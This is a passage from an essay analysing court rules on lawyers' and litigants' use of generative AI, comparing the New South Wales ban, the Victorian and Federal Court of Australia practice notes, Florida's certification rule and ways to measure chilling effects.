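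These figures are strong evidence against a general collapse in AI use. But they do not directly test the 2023 prediction, because the orders that Grossman and colleagues criticised came from federal judges and do not apply in California's county courts.

Federal figures are more relevant, and they also show no sign of a general decline in AI use. *Pro Se Automation*, a study of about 4.6 million federal civil cases, found that the share with a self-represented party rose from a long-term level of about 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. *The New Pro Se* (2026) looked for AI in the text of federal complaints using variation in sentence length, variety of vocabulary, and the frequency of words typical of AI. It found a net increase of 9.8% in flagged complaints, and of 13.9% among those not written on a standard form. The study describes its measure as a proxy for AI use, not a detector.

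Heavy penalties have not deterred everyone from using AI. Charlotin said in OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) that he had recently received ten hallucination cases from ten courts in one day.

### Who might still hold back

Overall use of AI can rise steeply even if a rule discourages some people from using a helpful tool. Suppose that 10% of a court's 1,000 lawyers use AI for drafting when it adopts a vague rule. Over the next two years, 900 lawyers ignore the rule, and the share of them using AI rises to 40%. The other 100 worry about the rule, and their share stays at 10%. Overall use reaches 37%, and a researcher who sees only the overall increase would probably conclude that the rule had discouraged nobody.

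The lawyers who avoid AI because of a rule are likely to be the careful ones, since a rule deters only people who know about it. Large firms have compliance staff who read every practice note, and a lawyer who appears in ten courts may follow the strictest rule in all of them to avoid mistakes. These are also the people most likely to check what AI writes, so a vague rule could reduce careful use while careless use continues.

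People who write in a second language have another reason to worry. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites research in which detectors disproportionately flagged the writing of non-native English speakers as AI-generated. The best recent detectors make far fewer such errors on ordinary text, but a litigant whose writing was flagged by an older one may not know that. Someone who fears a false accusation may stop using a translation program that the court allows.

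Evidence of these effects is hard to find in court records. Karst's *Chilling Effect* (1986), which discusses free speech, notes that people who are too afraid to speak do not get prosecuted, so they cannot challenge the law themselves. Similarly, a lawyer's decision not to use AI for a lawful task produces no judgment for researchers to count.

### What self-represented litigants could lose

About three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed in US state courts each year involve at least one person without a lawyer, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026). In New York eviction cases in 2013, 98% of tenants had no lawyer. Daniel Linna, a law and technology lecturer at Northwestern University, told Law360 that a complete ban on generative AI takes a valuable resource from people who cannot afford a lawyer and do not qualify for legal aid. He suggested that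 judges check these litigants' citations with the research tools courts already pay for.

How much such people would lose depends on how much AI helps them. Lou and Shin point out that legal AI is usually tested on questions in which an expert has already picked out the relevant facts. A tenant asking for help may instead bury the crucial date in a long story or leave it out. When Lou and Shin altered exam questions to resemble this kind of input, three AI models performed worse. They fear that better AI will help lawyers more than people without lawyers.

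*The New Pro Se* reports that 61.1% of AI-flagged complaints in federal court ended in dismissal, compared with 53.6% in the comparison group, and that the flagged complaints were no more likely to win. But AI may have led people to file weak claims they would otherwise have dropped, which would raise the dismissal rate even if AI improved every document. The flagged complaints were also more likely to come from people with no earlier cases on record, so serial litigants do not seem to explain the growth in self-representation. That growth did not closely match the groups with the least money, however, so it may not be reaching the people who most need help.

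A chatbot can also help people who don't win their cases. It may, for example, help a tenant answer an eviction claim on time and avoid an automatic loss, even if the tenant eventually has to move. Dan Ho, a co-author of the Stanford study, told Focal News that AI "could improve the quality of complaints" compared with having little access to legal knowledge. He also worried that it would produce unreliable arguments even without inventing cases. A sensible rule for these litigants would preserve the help and make the chatbot's output easier to check. Most of those caught with false citations get only a warning, but someone who has read that a judge may dismiss their claim could still decide that using a chatbot is too risky.

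### Document review in New South Wales

Before a trial, each side may have to hand over thousands of documents, and somebody has to find the few that matter. Generative AI can read them, sort them by issue and summarise them. In November 2024, the Supreme Court of NSW's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) appeared to prohibit this for the other side's documents. Its original paragraph 9 barred anyone from entering information covered by the "Harman" undertaking into any generative AI program. When a party has to produce documents, this undertaking limits the other side's use of them to that case. The paragraph also covered subpoenaed documents and had no exception for secure systems.

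KordaMentha (2024), a consultancy that had already argued for AI document review, objected that the ban would hurt poorer litigants most. An employee who sues a large company may produce few documents but receive a huge number. Suppose the company hands over 60,000 documents, and a lawyer charges A$250 an hour and can read 60 documents an hour. Reading them all takes 1,000 hours and costs A$250,000. If an AI program does the first review for A$50,000 and the lawyer spends 100 hours checking it, the total is A$75,000. In a claim worth A$200,000, that saving could determine whether the employee can afford to continue.

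The original note probably did not stop lawyers from using older review software, which learns to rank documents by relevance without writing any text, so the example may exaggerate the loss. Not all lawyers shared KordaMentha's view of the note. The president of the Law Society of NSW welcomed it as "an historic step" in the society's *Supreme Court AI guidance to safeguard justice* (2024).

The Supreme Court of NSW's *AI Practice Note* (2025) announced a change to paragraph 9 on 28 January 2025, six days before the note took effect, and described it as a response to concerns raised in writing and at a briefing. The amended note expressly permits "the summarising or review of documents and transcripts", subject to the confidentiality conditions described earlier for documents produced under compulsion. The amendments also resolved an inconsistency that KordaMentha had noticed. The original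 definition of generative AI left out software that produces chronologies, even though such software carries similar risks. McCullough Robertson's *Gen AI practice notes amended following consultation with legal profession* (2025) explains that the definition now includes this software, but the note allows people to use it.

The strict version therefore never stopped a document review once the note applied, although some firms may have postponed their plans for ten weeks. Under the amended version, a large firm with a secure system can meet the conditions fairly easily. A small firm may struggle to judge a supplier's contract, and a self-represented employee with a free chatbot often cannot meet the conditions. Some of that discouragement is justified, because the documents contain other people's secrets. A free, court-approved program for self-represented litigants would protect those secrets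 without leaving one side to read 60,000 documents alone.

### Discouragement that courts want

Neilson reports that Andrew Bell, the chief justice of New South Wales, said the limits were meant to keep inaccuracy and "laziness" out of the legal profession. If a lawyer stops asking a chatbot to improve on what a witness remembers, the rule has worked. Only the loss of lawful and useful uses counts toward Schauer's argument, though critics sometimes count every abandoned use as a loss.

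Discouraging some lawful filings can also be reasonable, because people other than the filer have to spend time reading them. A chatbot can write 60 pages in minutes. If a judge and an opposing lawyer each need two minutes a page, they spend a total of four hours reading. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare* reports that the number of lawsuits filed without a lawyer in US federal courts has nearly doubled since ChatGPT became popular, and estimates that one complaint in five contains text written by AI.

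AI may not be responsible for all the extra work. Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* reports that civil cases in US state courts rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, but a researcher at the National Center for State Courts said administrators did not know whether AI was the cause. More lawsuits may also mean that fewer people with good claims are giving up. A page limit would deal with long documents better than a vague warning about AI.

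### How to measure a chilling effect

No published study appears to have measured how much lawful AI use court rules prevent. Older claims about chilled speech have a similar weakness. Kendrick (2013), in *Speech, Intent, and the Chilling Effect*, accepts that the effect is real but argues that concern about it is hard to turn into precise legal rules. The growth in AI use has been measured, if imperfectly, but the claims that AI orders deter careful lawyers, or that the original New South Wales text would have made cases unaffordable, are still predictions.

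Researchers could start by comparing courts that adopt a new rule with similar courts that do not. They would take random samples of filings from both groups, before and after the rule, and estimate what share show signs of AI. Suppose the share rises from 20% to 28% in courts with the rule and from 20% to 35% in the others. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the rule reduced visible AI use by 7 percentage points. To learn whether it discouraged permitted uses or only forbidden ones, the researchers would have to measure the two separately. They would also need an anonymous survey, because people may hide their AI use rather than stop.

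| Change compared with courts that have no new rule | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Forbidden use falls and permitted use does not | The ban works as intended |
| Permitted use falls too | The rule has a chilling effect |
| Neither falls | People ignore the rule or do not know about it |
| Visible use falls but people anonymously report using AI as much as before | People hide their use |

An experiment could avoid relying on detectors. *Can Humans Detect AI?*, a small 2026 study of writing under different levels of scrutiny, recorded what its participants' chatbot wrote and scored each finished text on its overlap with those records, from near 0 for no meaningful overlap to near 1 for an almost complete copy. Researchers could give lawyers a similar chatbot and ask them to write a brief and a witness statement. Each lawyer would randomly receive one of four sets of instructions: no AI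 rule, a precise duty to check citations, a vague duty with heavy penalties, or a ban on AI for the witness statement only.

All four groups could lawfully use AI for the brief, so if a group with a rule used it less than the group without one, the difference would be a chilling effect. If 60% of lawyers normally used the chatbot, the researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50%. They should also check the accuracy of the briefs, because the loss matters less if the lawyers who gave up AI wrote more accurate ones without it. But participants would face no real penalty, so the experiment might underestimate the fear that a real court can cause.

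A study of filed documents alone would miss self-represented litigants who gave up before filing. A court could randomly send half of the people facing eviction a plain guide to using AI and checking its answers, and send the other half the usual notice with the text of the rule. It could then compare how many in each group responded on time, cited false cases, and kept their homes.

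## How each kind of rule has been revised as AI changed

The Supreme Court of New South Wales's *Generative AI Practice Note and Judicial Guidelines* (2024) was already slightly out of date when it appeared in November. It gave Google Bard as an example of generative AI, though Google had renamed Bard Gemini nine months earlier. The mistake did no harm because the list was only illustrative. Supporters of responsibility rules argue that bans have the same weakness on a larger scale, since new technology soon makes them outdated.

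The histories of these rules only partly support that argument. Lawyers' objections and differences between courts have prompted more revisions than new AI abilities have, and some institutions have become stricter as AI has improved.

### New South Wales keeps its ban

The court issued the note on 21 November 2024, to take effect on 3 February 2025, and invited lawyers to a briefing on 2 December. A year later Andrew Bell, the state's chief justice, called the November text an "exposure draft" in *Use of Generative AI* (Bell, 2025). He had issued it as a finished practice note, but the ten-week delay let lawyers find its faults before it applied to anyone.

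The January 2025 amendments, which allowed AI document review, also exempted translation software and permitted the use of AI in preparatory work for witness statements, according to McCullough Robertson. The Supreme Court of NSW presented these two smaller changes as clarifications. None of the amendments depended on improvements in AI during those ten weeks.

Neilson reported that Bell had refused at the briefing to exempt AI programs that law firms built for themselves. The amended note still bans using these programs for witness evidence, but it lets lawyers put subpoenaed documents into secure ones. That distinction makes sense, because a secure program can keep a document confidential and still change what a witness says.

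The court also added restrictions to the state's civil procedure rules, including a new rule 35.3B on AI in affidavits, according to the legal publisher By Lawyers, so relaxing the ban would probably require amending two texts.

Bell had promised to review the note after its first year. In August 2025, he told barristers that some of his concerns had grown since the note began, according to *Chief Justice not ready to scrap restrictive GenAI rule* (Neilson, 2025). He opened the review on 17 November and gave lawyers until 18 December to comment. In *The year that was*, from February 2026, Bell (2026) called some of their suggestions very useful but expected the note to remain "broadly unchanged", with an updated version likely in March. UNSW's list of court guidance, current to 9 June, still marked the note as under review. It is unclear whether the court had published the update by early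 December.

Bell's February speech gave several reasons for continued concern. A report that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for an Australian government department contained invented references and a false quotation attributed to a judge. A 312-page judgment in Scotland included quotations that did not appear in the decisions it cited. Charlotin's database listed about 55 Australian cases, the third-highest total for any country. These are good reasons to check citations, which the note already requires, but poor evidence about the ban on AI in witness statements, because an invented reference is a different problem from an altered memory. The court could learn more from its own files, for example by counting how often experts have asked for leave to use AI and checking whether the resulting reports caused any trouble.

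Improvements in AI also weaken some reasons for a ban more than others. In an August 2026 speech (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2026), the Master of the Rolls, the senior civil judge in England and Wales, listed Bell's reasons for what Bell calls a "relatively conservative" approach. They include poor training data, bias, breaches of confidentiality and hallucinations. A ban that existed only to prevent hallucinations should end once they become rare enough. But even a better chatbot's words are not the witness's own, so that reason for the ban remains.

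### Victoria and the Federal Court of Australia

Victoria's Supreme Court started from the opposite position in May 2024, when it issued guidelines that encouraged cautious and open use of AI. KordaMentha's *Do no Harman Gen AI*, which criticised the first New South Wales text, preferred the Victorian approach over "excluding entire use cases from consideration". The Victorian Law Reform Commission then studied AI in the state's courts. Its report reached parliament in February 2026, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Supreme Court of Victoria issues AI guidelines for court users*. Three months later, the court replaced its guidelines with a practice note, SC Gen 25.

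Under the Supreme Court of Victoria's new note (2026), people are responsible for their documents whether or not they used AI. KordaMentha had described the old guidelines as general, but the note is quite specific about checking. People should confirm that every authority exists and supports the point, and that every quotation is accurate. They must also be ready to identify the passages AI produced and explain how they checked them. The court still allows AI but asks more of the people who use it. In a speech twelve days later, *Victorian Justice Leaders AI Forum* (2026), the court hoped that clear requirements would increase confidence in the technology.

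The Federal Court of Australia took longer to write a rule. Its chief justice made a public statement about AI in March 2025, but at the end of April the judges were still considering whether to issue guidelines or a practice note, according to the court's *Notice to the Profession* (2025). The court issued its *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (2026) on 16 April 2026, more than fourteen months after the New South Wales note took effect. The wait gave the judges time to consult and to see how other courts' rules worked, but it left lawyers to work out for themselves what their general duties required.

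The Federal Court is more permissive because it gives more weight to AI's benefits. Its practice note says AI could make litigation more efficient, reduce legal costs and widen access to justice. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice to the Profession* (2026) says the aim is to balance the administration of justice with responsible use of new technology, while keeping parties accountable for what they file. In the law firm Piper Alderman's opinion, given in *The Federal Court's new practice note*, a complete ban on AI is "increasingly unfeasible", but the court did not give this as a reason.

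| Question | New South Wales, 2025 text | Federal Court, April 2026 | Victoria, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May AI help to write a witness's account? | No, apart from preparatory work | Yes, if the account reflects the witness's own recollection, knowledge or experience | Yes, with particular caution, if it reflects the witness's own knowledge and words |
| May an expert use AI in a report? | Only with leave | Yes, but the opinion and reasoning must be the expert's own | Yes, with particular caution |
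| May an AI tool check citations? | Yes, but not on its own | The note sets no method, but warns that AI may confirm false information | A tool's confirmation does not count as a check |
| When must people disclose AI use? | In submissions, through the required verification, and in permitted expert reports | For some uses in evidence, and whenever the court asks | When the court asks |

A permissive rule can be harder to follow than a ban. The Federal Court has no list of forbidden uses, but it warns that in some circumstances using AI "at all" would be inappropriate, and people have to recognise those circumstances themselves. Witnesses must disclose any use of AI that could reasonably be expected to affect whether the court admits their evidence or how the court uses it. Most witnesses, unlike lawyers, can't make an informed guess about that.

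Reed, the lawyer in the invented example, would still break Victoria's rule on witness statements. Reed's chatbot removed the neighbour's doubt, so the statement did not reflect the neighbour's own knowledge and words. The statement would have been just as improper if Reed had written it by hand, so the court will not need to amend this rule when new software appears. Somebody must still prove what the neighbour first said.

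### One rule for the whole of Florida

Some local courts in Florida had told people to disclose AI use, so a lawyer's duties depended on where the case was. The state's Supreme Court introduced the certification of legal authorities in June 2026 to create a single statewide duty. The certification covers accuracy instead of tools, so it will probably need little revision, because whether a cited case exists doesn't depend on the program that found it.

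The effect on the older orders is less clear. Florida does not allow a local administrative order to be inconsistent with a statewide court rule. But a lawyer can both disclose AI use and cite real cases, so the two duties do not obviously conflict. Given the Supreme Court's aim, local judges should probably treat their disclosure orders as superseded, but a cautious lawyer may keep obeying any order still on a court's website.

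A new rule can avoid this doubt by naming the text it replaces, as Victoria's does. Even then, lists kept by other organisations can include the old text for a time. The Law Society of NSW's list of court protocols, current to the day Victoria's practice note took effect, included both the new note and the 2024 guidelines, so a lawyer who opened the wrong link could have read guidance that no longer applied.

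### Bans that ended and bans that began

Two well-known bans from early 2023 did not last the year. One was in New York City, where the education department blocked ChatGPT on school networks and devices in January because of concerns about learning, safety and accuracy. Students could still use it at home. In May the schools chancellor, David Banks, wrote on the education news site Chalkbeat that the early fear had overlooked the technology's potential, and that students would need to understand it in the world where they would work. The city dropped the ban.

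In January 2023, the editor-in-chief of the journal *Science*, Holden Thorp, announced in an editorial that authors could not use text from ChatGPT or similar tools, and that breaking the rule would count as scientific misconduct. In November the journal replaced this ban with a rule that let authors use AI if they disclosed it, gave details of the tool and the prompts, and took responsibility for the accuracy of the work. It kept tighter limits on AI-generated images and on reviewers' use of AI.

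Chatbots still invented references when both bans ended, so greater reliability can't have been the main reason for ending them. Both bans covered a general tool with many harmless uses, and neither institution could see what people did with it at home. Under the bans, a teacher could not use a school computer to show students how a chatbot makes mistakes, and a scientist who wrote English as a second language could not openly ask one to improve a paragraph.

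The law school at the University of California, Berkeley, moved in the opposite direction. In 2026 it restricted students' use of AI in coursework, whereas its 2023 policy had let them use AI for research and to correct grammar. Better AI can strengthen the case for this kind of rule because a law school, unlike a client who mainly wants a good brief, wants evidence that the student could write one. A student whose chatbot made obvious mistakes in 2023 had to learn some contract law to correct them. If a program can now write an excellent essay by itself, the student can submit it and learn much less, and the teacher can infer little about the student's ability from the grade.

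Legislatures and courts have also banned AI therapy, nudification apps and the use of AI in oral argument, in response to harmful or doubtful uses that AI had made easier. For example, reading a chatbot's answers to a judge became practical only when chatbots could reply within seconds. Most of the new bans are narrow, whereas the two that ended were broad. A few well-known examples are not enough to establish a general pattern, though, because unchanged bans attract less attention.

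### An old ban applied to a chatbot

Some bans have covered AI without any revision, such as the ban on coaching witnesses in English criminal courts. In *R v Momodou* (2005), the Court of Appeal distinguished coaching from helping witnesses become familiar with the court. Someone may explain who sits where and what cross-examination is, but may not rehearse the witness's evidence.

In *R v FGD*, the 2026 rape case, the Court of Appeal applied this ban to the complainant's AI-written practice questions and answers, although the judges in 2005 could not have had chatbots in mind. The ban concerns how preparation affects a witness's evidence, so it does not depend on who or what provides the preparation.

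A specific ban on using AI to prepare for court would have stopped a nervous witness from asking a chatbot what happens in a courtroom, which is harmless if the answer is accurate. It also would have failed to stop a friend from rehearsing the witness's answers with them. The old ban handles both cases correctly.

Witnesses who do not know about the old ban still need a warning, because someone who asks a chatbot for practice questions may think they are just being conscientious. Without any change to the law, police and lawyers can tell witnesses plainly not to rehearse their evidence with anyone, including a chatbot. The ban can stay technology-neutral because they can update the warning as people adopt new tools.

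The same method could work for witness statements. A rule might forbid anyone to change a witness's meaning or degree of certainty, whatever tool they use. It would cover changes made by a lawyer as well as by a chatbot, and translation software would not need an exemption. But a judge would have to decide whether the meaning had changed, which is harder to establish than the use of ChatGPT when a witness admits it. New South Wales also bans the tool, so when someone admits using it, judges there need not compare the statement with the witness's first account.

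### Drafting devices that help rules last

The simplest way to keep a rule current is to promise to review it. Clause 26 of the New South Wales note provides for periodic review because generative AI is developing rapidly, but it sets no date. Bell's undertaking set a date for starting the review but not for finishing it. The Supreme Court of Victoria also intends to review its guidelines for judges as the technology and the court's experience change. A deadline for publishing the result would be more useful to lawyers, who need to know whether to buy software or train staff under the existing rules.

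A review also needs information, and Australia's Federal Court expects disclosures of AI use to help it review its practice note. But Canada's Federal Court received hardly any such declarations. If Australians disclose as rarely, the judges will learn mostly about the people who comply, who may be the least troublesome users. An anonymous survey of lawyers would give a better picture.

A court can adjust a ban without rewriting it by granting leave. For example, a judge in New South Wales can allow an expert to use AI on a very large data set. If judges grant leave for the same kind of analysis twenty times without problems, the court has good grounds for exempting it. But if an application costs A$2,000 and the program would save the expert only A$1,500 of work, nobody will apply, and the judges will never learn whether that use is safe. The court also cannot use leave to relax the central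 ban in New South Wales, because leave is not available for the witness's own account.

Defining AI by its function keeps a rule from depending on product names. The New South Wales note covers programs that create new content, so it didn't need to change when Bard was renamed. It also covers a search engine that starts to write personalised answers. Definitions by function still sometimes need correcting. Within ten weeks, the court moved translation software out of its definition and chronology software into it.

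A lower court can keep its rule on AI current by adopting another court's rule along with any future amendments. The Local Court of NSW's *Practice Note* (2026) adopts the Supreme Court's rule this way in a few lines. The state's Land and Environment Court had its own note, which began on 3 February 2025, and a replacement took effect nine days later. Automatic adoption avoids this redrafting and keeps the courts consistent. However, the Supreme Court may draft an amendment with large commercial cases in mind, and it will then also apply to a self-represented person disputing a small debt in the Local Court.

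The Federal Court of Australia keeps material that dates quickly out of its practice note. It considers updating all the relevant information there impractical, so it refers people to a separate web page, *Generative AI Resources*. Staff can edit such a page when an AI program changes, without formally amending the practice note. The court must keep binding duties in the practice note, because lawyers cannot reasonably be expected to reread a web page before every filing.

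### Do responsibility rules adapt better?

US Rule 11 is good evidence that rules holding users responsible can work without being rewritten as AI changes. Its main features date from 1993, and thirty years later a judge used it to penalise the lawyers in *Mata v Avianca* without any new wording about AI. A ban on an AI use needs a definition of AI and a list of exemptions, and New South Wales had to adjust both before its practice note on generative AI took effect.

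Responsibility rules lose some of their advantage over bans when they specify how to check AI output. New South Wales first forbade lawyers to verify citations with AI, then allowed AI to help. More than a year later, Victoria adopted a position close to the one New South Wales had abandoned. Under Victoria's note and Ireland's HC 142, one AI tool cannot confirm what another has written. This is a sensible precaution while citation checkers miss many errors. If they become more reliable than manual checking, Victoria will have to amend the clause, as it would an outdated ban.

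The number of amendments does not clearly favour the permissive courts either. Victoria replaced its whole text after two years, while New South Wales left its central ban unchanged until at least June 2026. The ban may have lasted well, or the court may have been slow to change it.

A vaguer duty needs fewer amendments because judges revise it case by case. Suppose Reed runs every citation in a brief through a checking program, reads the two judgments it flags, and misses a third citation that misdescribes a real case. One judge may find this check reasonable and another may find it careless. Neither decision would change the rule's wording, but the second would make the rule stricter.

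Judges can also raise the standard as technology improves. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 US case, an appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible after barges the tugs were towing sank in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and the court did not accept that following the industry's usual practice was enough. By the same reasoning, a judge could decide that a lawyer was careless not to run a cheap citation checker, even if most lawyers did not use one.

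This flexibility can be unfair to the first person affected. The lawyer would learn of the higher standard only when the judge applied it to a brief already filed. New South Wales, by contrast, gave ten weeks' notice of its ban, and its original text included a temporary duty for experts who wrote reports during those weeks.

Case-by-case revision also shifts the burden from the court to the people in dispute. Suppose AI changes enough to require an amendment every two years, and each amendment takes a court 100 hours. If a vague duty instead adds five hours of argument about what counts as checking to each of 20 hearings a year, lawyers and judges spend 200 hours over the same period, and clients pay for much of that time. With only two such hearings a year, the total is 20 hours, which is less than the amendment would take. A court with many such hearings therefore has more reason to write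 down what an adequate check involves.

It could do so without locking in a method for years by keeping the duty general and listing, on a separate page, dated examples of checks that judges had accepted or rejected. Those examples would not bind a judge, but a lawyer who had followed the current ones would have a good defense against an accusation of carelessness.
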